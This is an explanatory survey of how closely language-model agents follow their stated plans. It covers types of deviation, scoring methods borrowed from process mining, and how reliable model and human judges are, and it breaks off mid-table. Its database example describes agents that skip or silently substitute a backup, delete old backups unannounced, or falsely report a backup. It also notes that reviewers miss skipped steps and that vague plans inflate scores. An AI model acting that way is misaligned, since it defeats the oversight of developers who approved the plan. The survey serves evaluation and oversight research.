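# How closely language-model agents follow their stated plans

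## Stated plans, executed actions and the ways they can differ

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling software tools, reading what they return, and acting again until it finishes the task or needs a person's help. Many agents write a plan before they start, and others work from a plan that a developer put in their instructions. Plan fidelity is how closely the agent's executed actions match the plan. Papers on the subject mostly use "adherence" or "compliance" for the same thing.

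Fidelity matters in practice because people often read the plan and skip the actions. A programmer may spend five minutes reading a one-page plan for changing a database, approve it, and never look at the dozens of commands that follow. This is a sensible way to supervise the work if the commands match the plan, but otherwise the programmer has approved a plan that the agent didn't carry out.

### How an agent acts

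A language model by itself only produces text. It can delete a file or send an email only through the ordinary software around it, which developers call the harness. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers building on Claude models, describes the exchange. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools with the inputs each one takes. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a command to run. The application runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. The model "never runs anything on its own", so every effect an agent has on the world passes through code that could, in principle, block it.

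The execution trace is the record of each call an agent makes, with its arguments and result. Anyone who wants to know what the agent did has to look at the trace.

Most agents also write between calls. The usual design goes back to *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, and cycles through a short written thought, one action and one observation. At step t, the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is everything it has observed and done so far. It draws its next action from a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a probability distribution over actions given that context. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, and calls an action from L a thought. A thought âₜ doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It only extends the context to cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ).

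A plan enters the loop in the same way, as text in the context alongside the error messages and file contents. The policy conditions on all of this text at once, and the plan has no special status in the formula.

### What holds an agent to its plan

Usually, very little makes an agent follow its plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, describe the plans in programming agents' instructions as "only advisory and without enforcement". At each step the model reasons about its current context and picks an action, which may not fit the plan.

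*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways for software to use an agent's plan. In one, a planner writes a plan and adds it to the context of an ordinary ReAct loop, where the model is free to ignore it. In the other, the plan's structure becomes the program's control flow. The paper's sequential executor, for example, has the agent carry out the current step, checks the outcome, and revises the remaining steps if needed. The software tracks which step the agent is on, but the model still chooses what to do within each step. *Osprey* (2025), a framework for running safety-critical machinery such as particle accelerators, generates and stores a complete plan before the agent calls any tool, and lets operators approve, edit or reject individual steps.

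Plans in popular coding agents are closer to advisory than binding. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a "plan mode" in which it explores the code and drafts a plan before changing anything. In a blog post, *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the programmer Armin Ronacher found that the plan was a text file with no further structure, which the agent read back and started working from when it left plan mode. He also found that the rule against editing during planning was enforced mostly through prompting. Anthropic's newer documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes stricter enforcement, with Claude Code blocking edits in most sessions until the user approves the plan.

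That gate controls when the agent may begin. After approval, the session switches to a permission mode the user chooses. These modes sort actions by kind, such as reading, editing or running commands, rather than by their place in the plan. In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model reviews actions before they run and by default blocks some dangerous kinds, including migrations of production databases. This reviewer can block a harmful action, but it is less able to catch a skipped step, such as a backup the agent never attempts, because there is no call to review.

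Some tools only record a plan, so marking a step as done in one does not perform the step. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, the model uses a tool named update_plan to note what it has done and what remains. According to *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026), a change merged on August 31, 2026 switched the tool from always-on to optional.

### Three kinds of stated plan

A stated plan is text that describes an agent's actions before the agent takes them. It can come from the agent's instructions: developers of programming agents commonly put a standing procedure in the system prompt, the text that opens every session. The procedure that Liu and colleagues study has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and validate the fix. This plan is the same for every bug, and the agent didn't write it.

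An agent may instead write a plan for the whole task. Several companies now offer plan modes that do this. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes them in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and xAI's *Plan Mode* documents another. The agent reads the code, then proposes which files it will change and how, and the developer can send the plan back for revision. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them from, defines a plan as a list of steps or a formatted document that the agent can update as it works.

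The shortest stated plan is the intention an agent announces just before a single action, and it covers only that action. An example is a ReAct thought such as "I should check the settings first."

An agent's initial plan and its later thoughts can differ from each other as well as from its actions. An agent can do exactly what it states in each thought and still drift from the plan, because each new thought responds to the latest result and doesn't have to mention the plan. Anyone who claims that an agent "does what it says" therefore needs to specify which text they mean.

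### Deviations, with a database as the example

Suppose a developer asks an agent to update an application's database, and the agent writes a four-step plan: read the config file, back up the database, run the migration, and run the tests. A migration is a script that changes how a database organizes its data, and people make a backup first because some migrations destroy data. The table shows five traces that differ from this plan.

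| Type of deviation | What the agent did | What it wrote about the change beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | Read the config, ran the migration, ran the tests | Nothing |
| Unannounced step | Read the config, backed up the database, deleted last month's backups to free space, ran the migration, ran the tests | Nothing |
| Silent substitution | Read the config, copied the table definitions without the data, ran the migration, ran the tests | Nothing |
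| Change of order | Read the config, ran the migration, backed up the database, ran the tests | Nothing |
| Open revision | Read the config, found the disk too full for a backup, saved the backup to a second disk, ran the migration, ran the tests | That the disk was full and the backup would go to the second one |

The skipped step is the simplest case, because no action carries out the backup. The change of order is just as bad here, even though all four steps happen, because a backup taken after the migration copies the changed database and cannot restore the old one. In other cases order hardly matters. If the agent had read the config file after making the backup, and the backup had not depended on the config, the developer would have lost nothing.

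An unannounced step is a consequential action that no planned step covers. The definition excludes the many small actions an agent takes to carry out a planned step, such as listing a folder to find the config file it plans to read, because a plan that mentioned them all would be as long as the trace. Deleting old backups would count if the plan didn't cover it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent's clean-up at the end of a session risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. Extra work can also be harmless or useful. Liu and colleagues count phases outside the plan against an agent's compliance score, but note that these phases are not necessarily bad.

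Silent substitution is probably the hardest of these to notice, because the agent does take an action where the plan calls for one. Copying the table definitions creates a file that looks like a backup but contains no data. Sun and colleagues give an example from research code in which an evaluation should count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, but the program instead accepts answers with a similar meaning. The program still runs and produces a score, but the score no longer measures exact matches.

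In an open revision, the agent states a change of plan before acting on it, and later actions count as faithful if they follow the revised plan. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this rule in the scoring instructions of *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, comparing actions with the original plan up to the first replan and with the new plan after that. An agent that deviates can still receive the top score if it explains the deviation and the cause was unforeseen and external. The original ReAct paper gives a simple example of open revision, in which a cook notices that there is no salt and decides, in words, to use soy sauce and pepper.

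An agent revises its plan openly only when it says what it is changing. If it writes "Now I will run the migration" and runs it without mentioning the planned backup, it has followed its immediate intention, but the backup is still a skipped step. "The database is only a test copy, so I will skip the backup" would be an open revision. That revision might be foolish, and a person who approved the original plan hasn't agreed to it. To get that agreement, the agent also has to stop and wait for an answer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent that does wait. While filing travel expenses, it finds that a hotel charge exceeds a cap and asks whether to look up the company's policy before trying again.

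### What fidelity does not measure

An agent can follow its plan faithfully and still do bad work because the plan is poor. If the plan had left out the backup, an agent that followed it perfectly would have run the migration with no way to undo it. Jia and colleagues score plan quality and plan adherence separately for this reason. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of users' complaints, also distinguishes "execution deviation", where the agent departs from a plan it had agreed with the user or told them about, from "planning failure", where the plan itself is unexpected or needlessly complicated. It has another category for agents that fail to adapt when circumstances change, so perfect fidelity isn't always what users want. Felder and colleagues make a related point from older research on human work, which treats plans as resources that orient people rather than scripts that settle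 everything they do.

Task success is also separate from whether an agent followed its plan. In the trace with no backup, the migration may go smoothly and every test may pass. Oota and colleagues point out that success alone cannot show whether an agent followed a deliberate plan or succeeded through memorization or chance. An agent can also carry out all four steps as written and end with failing tests because the migration script had a bug.

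The agent's final report may or may not be honest about a deviation. If the agent skipped the backup, it might say so, or it might write that it backed up the database. The deviation is the same in both cases, but only the second report is false. Admitting the omission afterwards doesn't make it an open revision, because the migration has already run. Jia and colleagues include a similar false report among their examples of bad tool use. In their example, a search returns no results, and the agent then asserts a specific fact as though the search had supplied it.

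Fidelity to a stated plan is different from faithful reasoning. Fidelity is how closely an agent's actions match its text, and anyone can check both in the trace. Reasoning is faithful if the text reflects the computation inside the model that produced the actions. Researchers mostly raise this question about the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. An agent might write "I will back up the database first" and then do so, when its training would have led it to make the backup anyway. The action matches the plan perfectly, but writing the sentence had no effect on it. Testing for such an effect requires changing the text and seeing whether the behavior changes too. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) took roughly this approach to ReAct, varying the example thoughts in the prompt to test whether agents'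 performance depended on them.

### Why the match matters

Approving dozens of actions one at a time is tiresome, and Anthropic observes that users sometimes stop paying attention to the approval prompts. In response, its plan mode has the user review the whole approach at the start, which moves oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) uses the term "co-planning" for joint work on goals before an agent starts, and includes it among the forms of oversight that developers practice.

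A person who approves a plan has approved the agent's actions only if those actions follow the plan. Felder and colleagues note that some developers treat the plan as a stand-in for the agent's work and assume that the agent followed it, which saves them effort in reviewing the code. This would be reasonable if agents reliably did what they planned, but Oota and colleagues measured this and found that they often don't.

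The inference also depends on how much detail the plan contains, because a vague plan is easy to follow and approving it settles little about what the agent may do. The step "Run the migration", for example, leaves out which database to use. If the agent runs it on the live database instead of the test copy, it has followed the plan as written but done something the developer never agreed to. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the arguments of a low-level call.

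Timing makes this worse because some actions cannot be undone. If an agent takes such an action before asking for approval, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes the exchange as notification rather than control. The developer in the example approved a risky migration on the understanding that a backup would exist. An agent that skips the backup removes the condition that made the approval reasonable, and if the migration destroys data, even an honest report will not recover it.

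## Aligning a written plan with an execution trace

A plan is usually a few lines of prose, while the execution trace of even a modest task may contain dozens of tool calls. To compare them, an evaluator splits the plan into steps, labels each action with the step it serves, pairs the two sequences, and scores any steps or actions left unmatched. Splitting and labeling take judgment, and although the rest is arithmetic, different methods of pairing and scoring can rank the same two traces differently.

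Much of the arithmetic comes from process mining, which uses computer logs to study how organizations carry out procedures such as filling an order or treating a patient. One branch, conformance checking, compares those logs with the intended procedure. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) adapted conformance checking to agents that use tools.

### Splitting the plan and labeling the trace

A step is checkable if some recorded action could show that the agent did it. "Back up the database" is checkable, but "take care with customer data" isn't, because no particular call would count as doing it. Oota and colleagues remove uncheckable text from a plan before scoring it. If no scorable steps remain, or they can't match any of those that do, they exclude the trace and report it separately. This is reasonable, but it means an agent whose plan is too vague to score drops out of the sample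 instead of getting a low score.

If the agent openly revises its plan, the evaluator splits the revised plan in the same way.

Labeling is harder, since a plan and a shell command may have few words in common. Liu and colleagues use fixed rules for the four phases of their standard plan: navigation, reproduction, patch and validation. Reading files counts as navigation, and editing the application's code counts as patching. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it. Running the project's existing tests is regression testing, which the standard plan doesn't include. Anything else, such as checking which packages the computer has, gets the label "General".

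One call can also carry out several steps. An agent might write a script that backs up the database, migrates it and runs the tests, then launch the script with a single command. An evaluator who looked only at the command could miss the backup. To address this, Liu and colleagues parse Python code that agents write and run on the spot, looking for file changes and tests. Process miners have a similar problem with incomplete logs. *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques* (2025) points out that a skipped activity and an unrecorded one leave the same gap in the log.

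A log doesn't always show the order of events. *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking* (van der Aa, Leopold and Weidlich, 2020) gives a hospital example in which staff recorded only the rough hour of each activity, so two pairs of events share a timestamp. The six events could have happened in four orders, only one of which follows the hospital's procedure. An agent that issues several tool calls at once can create the same ambiguity.

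### Matched moves, model moves and log moves

Let the four steps of the database plan be a (read the config file), b (back up the database), c (run the migration) and d (run the tests). Suppose the agent reads the config file, runs the migration, deletes last month's backups and runs the tests. The deletion isn't in the plan, so it gets a new letter, x, and the trace is a c x d. The best way to line up the two sequences is:

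| Plan | a | b | c | – | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | a | – | c | x | d |
| Type of move | matched | model move | matched | log move | matched |

A matched move, which process miners call a synchronous move, pairs a planned step with an action that carries it out. A model move is a planned step with no matching action, so it corresponds to a skipped step. "Model" here refers to the process model, meaning the written procedure, not the language model. A log move is an action with no matching planned step, and it corresponds to an unannounced step if the action has consequences.

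*Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) defines the standard cost function, in which a matched move costs 0 and a model move or log move costs 1. The alignment in the table costs 2, while another that leaves both copies of c unmatched costs 4. The optimal alignment is the one with the lowest total cost.

A cost of 2 is a bigger departure from a plan of four steps than from a plan of forty. The usual correction, as Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, describe it, divides by the cost of the worst case:

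fitness = 1 − (cost of the optimal alignment) / (cost of the worst alignment)

The worst alignment matches no planned step to an action. With four planned steps and four actions, it has four model moves and four log moves, for a total of 8, so the fitness of the example is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

The formula is simpler when the plan is a plain list. If the plan has m steps, the trace has n labeled actions, and the best alignment matches L pairs, then m − L steps and n − L actions are unmatched. The cost is therefore m + n − 2L, and the fitness is 2L / (m + n), or 6/8 in the example.

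In this version, fitness depends heavily on the length of the trace. If an agent carries out all four steps but takes forty actions to do it, and the other thirty-six all count as log moves, the fitness is 8/44, or about 0.18. To get a sensible number, the evaluator has to merge small actions into the steps they support.

A program can find the cheapest alignment by filling in a table. Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of aligning the first i steps with the first j actions, with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other entry is the smallest of these:

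- D(i − 1, j) + 1, for a model move
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, for a log move
- D(i − 1, j − 1), for a matched move, available only if step i and action j have the same label

The final entry, D(m, n), is the total penalty of the optimal alignment. A simpler method would match each plan step in order to the next action that fits, but this can undercount matches. If the plan starts with reading the config file, but the agent makes the backup, runs the migration and runs the tests first, the simpler method matches the config step to the last action. It then has no actions left for the other three steps, so it gives one match instead of the three given by the table.

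### Plans with choices, and steps that matter more

Many procedures permit more than one sequence, so the evaluator uses the one closest to the trace. At the end of the hospital procedure in van der Aa, Leopold and Weidlich's paper, staff either arrange a follow-up appointment or transfer the patient to the inpatient ward, then record the outcome. In one trace, staff never wrote a treatment plan, and they arranged both the appointment and the transfer. The paper's alignment has a model move for the treatment plan and a log move for the appointment. An alignment that treated the transfer as the extra action instead would be just as close. As van der Aa and colleagues note, an optimal alignment need not be unique, so an evaluator can know how far a trace deviates from the procedure without knowing exactly where it deviates.

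Agents write plans with alternatives too. In an example from Oota and colleagues, an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, has to heat a tomato and throw it away. The agent wrote one path for a tomato in the fridge and another for a tomato on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took the tomato from there. If "take tomato" counts as a match wherever the tomato was, the best alignment of the twenty actions in the excerpt selects the wrong path. The fridge path has an alignment cost of 17 and the countertop path 18, because opening the fridge is a step on the fridge path.

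Choices and parallel steps also make the search harder. Schwanen and van der Aalst show that computing an alignment is NP-complete even for process trees, a fairly simple class of procedures, so no known method is fast on every large case. Plans that are just a short list of steps don't have this problem.

Deviations don't all have to cost the same, but someone who knows what the steps are for has to set the costs. Under the standard cost function, skipping the config file and skipping the backup each cost 1 and give a fitness of 6/7, or 0.86, though few developers would consider them equally serious. Schwanen and van der Aalst mention cost functions that treat some activities as milestones, with an excessive penalty for leaving them out. If skipping the backup cost 10, the worst case for a three-action trace would be 16. Skipping the backup would then give a fitness of about 0.38, and skipping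 the config file about 0.94.

### Substitutions and changes of order

The standard alignment pairs a step with an action only if their labels match, so it has no move for a substitution. The agent that copied the table definitions without the data instead of making a backup has the trace a y c d, where y is that copy. The optimal alignment has a model move for b and a log move for y, so the cost is again 2 and the fitness is 0.75.

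Another agent might skip the backup and, for unrelated reasons, delete last month's backups before the migration. Its trace is a x c d, which gets the same alignment and score as the trace of the first agent, which made a useless backup. To tell the two apart, a person or a language model has to compare what the actions mean and judge whether the extra action replaced the missing one.

An overly broad label can hide the substitution. In PostgreSQL, a database system, the command pg_dump makes a backup, and the option --schema-only leaves out the data. If an evaluator labels every pg_dump command as a backup, including those with --schema-only, the trace becomes a b c d and its fitness is a perfect 1.0.

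Elkoussy and Perez do allow substitutions in one part of their framework, a distance between an agent's trace and a reference trace. Adding a call, omitting one, or calling a different tool adds 1 to the distance, while calling the same tool with different arguments adds 0.5. This is convenient when a tool's name largely identifies the action. But when a coding agent does most of its work through a single shell tool, almost any substitution is a change of arguments. Copying the definitions without the data would add 0.5, half as much as making no backup, even though neither leaves the developer with data to restore.

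A change of order also appears as one model move and one log move. *Business Process Variant Analysis* (2019) gives the example of a purchase in which the approval came before the card payment instead of after it, so the alignment shows the approval once as a log move and once as a model move. Since both moves have the same label, a program could recognize them as a single displaced step, which it can't do for a substitution.

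According to *Beyond Log and Model Moves in Conformance Checking* (2024), standard methods report only inserted and skipped events, even when several of these together amount to a wrong order or a needless repetition.

"Fitness" has more than one definition. *Business Process Variant Analysis* divides matched moves by all moves, which gives 2/4, or 0.5, for the purchase. The worst-case formula gives 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, for the same alignment, so fitness values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

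### Scoring phases instead of actions

Liu and colleagues don't pair individual actions. They ask which phases appear in the trace and in what order each one first appears. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, m the number of phases, and S the set of phase labels that occur in the trace. The measure has three parts, which they call plan phase compliance (PPC), plan order compliance (POC) and plan phase fidelity (PPF):

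PPC = |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ|

POC = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m

PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ S|

PPC is the share of planned phases that occur at all. In the formula for POC, iₖ is the position at which phase k first occurs, and LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the most positions one can keep, without rearranging them, so that each is larger than the one before. PPF falls when the trace contains phases outside the plan. The overall score, plan compliance, is the geometric mean of the three:

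PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

In one of the paper's traces, the agent runs reproduction tests in steps 1 to 4, starts navigating the code at step 5, patches at step 8 and validates at step 10. The plan puts navigation first, then reproduction, patching and validation, so the first occurrences in plan order are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence has three terms (1, 8, 10), so POC is 3/4. PPC and PPF are both 1 because the trace contains all four planned phases and no others. The overall score is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91.

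Another agent navigates for three steps, patches at step 4 and submits without writing a test. Two of the four phases occur, so PPC is 0.5. POC is also 0.5, because the two phases are in the right order but the formula still divides by four. With PPF at 1, the overall score is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63.

A missing phase therefore counts twice, once in PPC and once in POC. If POC covered only the phases that occur, the second agent would score about 0.79. An agent that never tests its work may deserve a larger penalty than one that tests too early, but the size of the difference comes from the formula, not from an estimate of harm.

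The labeling rules also limit which order errors POC can detect under the standard plan. A new test counts as reproduction only before the first edit and as validation only after it. Reproduction and validation therefore can't be out of order relative to patching, and only navigation can come too late. As a result, when all four phases occur, POC is always 1 or 3/4.

PPF also depends on the labels. One phase outside a four-phase plan lowers it to 4/5, whether the agent enters that phase once or fifty times. When Liu and colleagues added regression testing to the plan, PPF was 1.00 for every model, which suggests that "General" actions don't lower it. If so, an agent could delete files the user wanted to keep without lowering its PPF, as long as the rules labeled the deletion "General".

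### Requiring every step in order

Oota and colleagues grade each trace as pass or fail. Their program removes the plan steps that no action could show, then matches the remaining steps to the trace using rules about what each action does and to which object. A trace passes only if every remaining step has a match and the matches come in the planned order, though extra actions may come in between.

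One of their examples is a plan to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine, and put the mug in it. The agent looks at one countertop, goes to a second, finds a mug there, and does the rest as planned. The trace passes under the strict rule because all six steps have a match and the extra visit doesn't matter. An alignment would count that visit as a log move and give a fitness of 12/13, or 0.92. The strict rule is more lenient than the alignment here, which is sensible because the agent couldn't know where the mug was when it wrote the plan.

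The same tolerance lets serious additions through. The database agent that deletes last month's backups after making its own backup and before running the migration also passes, because all four planned steps still happen in order.

Under this rule, an action also counts as carrying out a step even if it didn't work. Oota and colleagues assess whether actions worked separately. In another of their traces, the agent issues a command to put a pepper shaker in a drawer, then immediately issues a second command to move it there. The first command may have had no effect, but it would still count.

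If a plan is scored only as completed or not completed, missing one step counts the same as missing five. On the ALFWorld tasks, one agent with a limited budget and plans of about six steps completed 87% of the planned steps on average, but finished the whole plan in only 58.7% of tasks. Both figures describe the same runs, so a reader's impression of the agent can depend on which one is reported.

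### How the measures compare

The table below applies the three measures to variations on the database example. Each planned step counts as a phase, and each kind of unplanned action has its own label.

| What the agent did | Trace | Alignment fitness | Phase score (PC) | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the backup | a c d | 0.86 | 0.83 | Fail |
| Deleted old backups as well | a b x c d | 0.89 | 0.93 | Pass |
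| Copied only the table definitions | a y c d | 0.75 | 0.77 | Fail |
| Made the backup after the migration | a c b d | 0.75 | 0.91 | Fail |
| Ran the migration twice | a b c c d | 0.89 | 1.00 | Pass |
| Ran a backup command that failed at once | a b c d | 1.00 | 1.00 | Pass |

Skipping the backup and making it too late are about equally bad for the developer, but alignment fitness and the phase score rank the two traces in opposite order. Fitness is lower for the late backup because the penalty is 2 for moving a step and 1 for omitting one. The phase score is lower for the skipped backup because the missing step reduces both PPC and POC.

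The second migration does not affect the phase score, which uses only the first occurrence of each phase, or the strict rule, which permits extra actions. It shows up only in the alignment, and only if the evaluator hasn't merged the two runs into one step.

The failed backup gets the maximum score on all three measures. Phase scores are especially likely to reward this kind of superficial effort, because a single action is enough to complete a phase. An agent that writes one test that could never fail gets the same credit for validation as one that tests its patch thoroughly. Telling them apart requires reading the arguments and results of the calls as well as their labels.

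An evaluator can also check only the constraints that matter, rather than the whole sequence. Elkoussy and Perez write these constraints in a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation". Each constraint has a weight, and the compliance score is 1 minus the violated weight divided by the total weight. For the database, one might give a weight of 3 to "a backup comes before the migration" and a weight of 1 each to reading the config file and running the tests. An agent that skipped the backup or made it after the migration would then score 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Constraints can also cover arguments and returned values, so one could require that the backup succeeded. The evaluator could also forbid deleting old backups, but would have to think of that beforehand.

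### How the size of the steps changes the score

All of these numbers depend on how finely the evaluator divides the plan. The agent in the earlier example, which reads the config file, skips the backup, runs the migration and runs the tests, has a fitness of 0.86 against the four-step plan. If the plan instead has only two steps, "prepare" and "migrate and test", the fitness rises to 1.0, because reading the config file counts as preparation and both steps have a match.

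A more detailed plan might divide the backup into four steps: check the disk space, export the data, copy the file to another machine, and confirm that it restores. With the same actions, the agent has now carried out three of the plan's seven steps, so the fitness is 6/10 and the phase score falls from 0.83 to 0.57. If the evaluator instead divides the migration into four steps, all of which the agent carries out, the fitness for the same actions rises to 12/13, or 0.92.

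Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their broad phases may leave out finer actions, but argue that the phases still capture the stages that determine compliance. Broad phases also make labeling easier, and when two of the authors labeled actions by hand, they agreed almost perfectly with the automatic labels. However, broad phases also allow an agent to get full credit for a phase it does badly or only partly.

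Step size matters less when every agent works from the same plan, because they are all scored on the same steps. When agents write their own plans, an agent can raise its score by planning in vaguer terms. The strict rule also puts detailed plans at a disadvantage, since each additional step is another chance to fail. An agent with a 90% chance of carrying out each step, independently of the others, would complete 66% of four-step plans and 43% of eight-step plans. Oota and colleagues therefore report their results by plan length as well as overall. This makes the comparison fairer, but two plans with the same number of steps can still differ greatly in how much each step commits the agent to do.

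## How reliable the judgments of plan fidelity are

A fidelity score depends on decisions about which actions carry out which steps, and those decisions can be wrong. Researchers have made them using fixed rules, human judges and language models. Checks against human judgment found almost perfect agreement in one setting and agreement only modestly better than chance in another.

### How a model judge scores a trace

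A model judge is a language model that receives a trace and a rubric and returns a score with reasons. Jia and colleagues built six of them for their Goal-Plan-Action framework, which sorts an agent's failures by whether they involve its goal, its plan, its actions or the links between them. One judge scores plan adherence, and the others score plan quality, tool choice, tool use, logical consistency and efficiency. All six ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

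The adherence judge reads the whole trace except for repeated messages that would make it too long for the model. Its prompt describes how the agent is built and gives examples of failures. In one example, the agent planned to find a climate report with its search tool but instead tried to open a file it had no reason to think existed.

The judge must find the plan before scoring anything. It looks for sections labeled "PLAN" and treats the first as the original and any later ones as revisions. If there are none, it may infer a plan from the agent's written thinking or a to-do list, and if that fails, it must report that it cannot find one. The prompt forbids it to fill gaps in the plan using what the agent did afterwards. This rule matters because a judge that reconstructed the plan from the actions would find that the actions matched it.

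Scores run from 0 to 3. To get a 3, the agent must carry out every step correctly and completely, and explain anything it skipped, reordered or changed. An agent gets a 0 if it omitted, reordered or replaced several steps without meaningfully trying to explain why. Scores of 1 and 2 share the same description, roughly that the agent did most of the plan and its minor deviations have plausible explanations. A skipped step counts against the agent even if skipping it didn't change the answer.

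### What the judge caught

Jia and colleagues tested the judges mainly on TRAIL, a collection of agent traces in which experts had marked the errors. They used 117 traces of a research agent answering questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools. The agent has a manager that writes a plan and hands parts of it to a search agent, which writes its own plans. The team developed the prompts on about half of the traces and tested them on the other 59, which contained 281 marked errors. People then read the judges' output and decided whether it identified each marked error.

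Together the six judges caught 267 of the 281 errors (95%) and pointed to the right place in the trace for 241 (86%). A single general-purpose judge caught at most 154. But six judges produce more criticism than one, which gives them more chances to mention any particular error.

The adherence judge's results are less impressive. Annotators had linked 65 of the 281 errors to plan adherence, and the judge caught 58 of them, a recall of 0.89. Its precision was only 0.52, which implies about 53 false alarms. Jia and colleagues suggest that some of these were real errors the experts had missed. But the accuracy they report matches a count over the 281 known errors, which would mean that annotators had found all 53 and put them in other categories. If so, the judge is good at detecting errors but poor at distinguishing a broken plan from, say, a badly formed tool call, and it would have attributed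 111 errors to adherence where annotators attributed 65.

Deciding whether a judge caught an error also requires judgment. When Jia and colleagues had a language model make that decision instead of people, the measured recall of the tool-use judge fell from 97% to 79%, even though the prompts and traces were the same.

They also compared the judge's 0-to-3 scores with scores from people, using kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

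κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The adherence judge reached a kappa of 0.77 on the test traces, which is good, and was fairly consistent when it scored the same trace repeatedly.

The framework's other main test used Snowflake Intelligence, a commercial agent that answers questions about a company's data. On 17 of its traces, the judges for logical consistency and efficiency agreed with human scores 82% of the time on a three-point scale. Jia and colleagues didn't run the adherence judge on these traces because the traces contained no visible plan. They therefore validated that judge on only one research agent, which labels its plans and whose search component writes a new one after at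 most four tool calls. Matching actions to a plan is much easier in that setup than when an agent runs forty commands after describing its plan in a paragraph of prose.

### How often people agree

If people can't agree on whether an agent followed its plan, it's unclear what a judge or a program should be trying to reproduce. The published figures vary enormously:

| What the raters judged | Raters | Kappa |
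|---|---|---|
| The phase of a single action in code repair | Two people and a program | 0.99 |
| The adherence score of a research agent's trace | A model judge and people | 0.77 |
| Whether an ALFWorld trace kept its plan | Two people | 0.35 |
| Whether an ALFWorld trace kept its plan | A rule-based verifier and each person | 0.31 and 0.34 |

The 0.99 comes from Liu and colleagues, who study agents that repair code. Two of them labeled 320 actions as navigation, reproduction, patch or validation without seeing the program's labels. Labeling actions this way is a narrow task with fairly clear answers, since editing the application's code is a patch and reading a file is navigation.

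The sample was also favorable to the program. Liu and colleagues took 20 traces for each of four models and picked the first action of each phase. This gave 320 actions from 80 traces, so every trace must have contained all four phases. The result is good evidence that an action the program labels a patch is one, but weaker evidence that the program detects every phase that occurs. It doesn't cover the miscellaneous actions that the program labels "General".

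In Oota and colleagues' study of agents in ALFWorld, two people independently read 100 traces and judged the broader question of whether each trace preserved the structure of its plan. They agreed on 71, modestly more than the 55 or so expected by chance, as implied by a kappa of 0.35.

One of the paper's example traces shows how such disagreements could arise. The agent planned to find a pillow, put it on the sofa, then look around for a second pillow and do the same with it. It found both pillows on the same armchair and issued commands to take both before it had placed either. It then put the first on the sofa, went back to the armchair and fetched the second. One reader might say that the agent never looked around for the second pillow and took it out of order, while another might say that it didn't need to look because it had already seen the pillow. Both readings seem reasonable, and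 a rule that requires only that the agent follow the planned order doesn't settle which is right.

Oota and colleagues use a program, the verifier, to pass or fail each trace. It agreed with each of the two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. Oota and colleagues take this as a sign that the verifier has no systematic bias, but a verifier stricter than both people could produce the same kappas. Checking for this would require comparing how many traces the verifier and each person passed.

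### What low agreement does to a reported rate

In the ALFWorld sample, the two people disagreed on 29 of 100 traces about whether the agent kept to its plan. The share of traces that both passed is therefore 29 points lower than the share that at least one passed. A paper could report any rate in that range and still agree with at least one of them on every trace.

Even random errors by a verifier can distort the average. Suppose agents keep their plans in 25% of traces, and the verifier misjudges one trace in five, whether or not the agent kept its plan. It correctly passes 20% of all traces and wrongly passes another 15%, so the reported rate is 35%. For a model whose true rate is 45%, the reported rate would be 47%. The gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to 12. If the verifier makes more mistakes on one model's traces than on another's, it can also create a gap where none exists.

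Missed matches affect long plans more than short ones. A verifier that misses 5% of completed steps would mark about 26% of perfectly executed six-step plans as unfaithful, and 40% of ten-step plans. If measured fidelity declines with plan length, some of that decline could therefore come from measurement error.

A verifier with errors like these can still distinguish an agent that nearly always follows its plan from one that rarely does. But the three models that Oota and colleagues tested on ALFWorld scored between 21.5% and 27.4%, which is too close to rank them reliably.

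### Scoring a plan that changes

When an agent revises its plan halfway through a task, the evaluator has to choose which version to score against. Both published rubrics use the plan in force, but they differ on what an agent has to do to justify a deviation and on how much weight to give extra actions.

| Question | Jia and colleagues | Oota and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What earns a 3? | Every step done correctly and completely | All or nearly all important steps done, with evidence in the trace |
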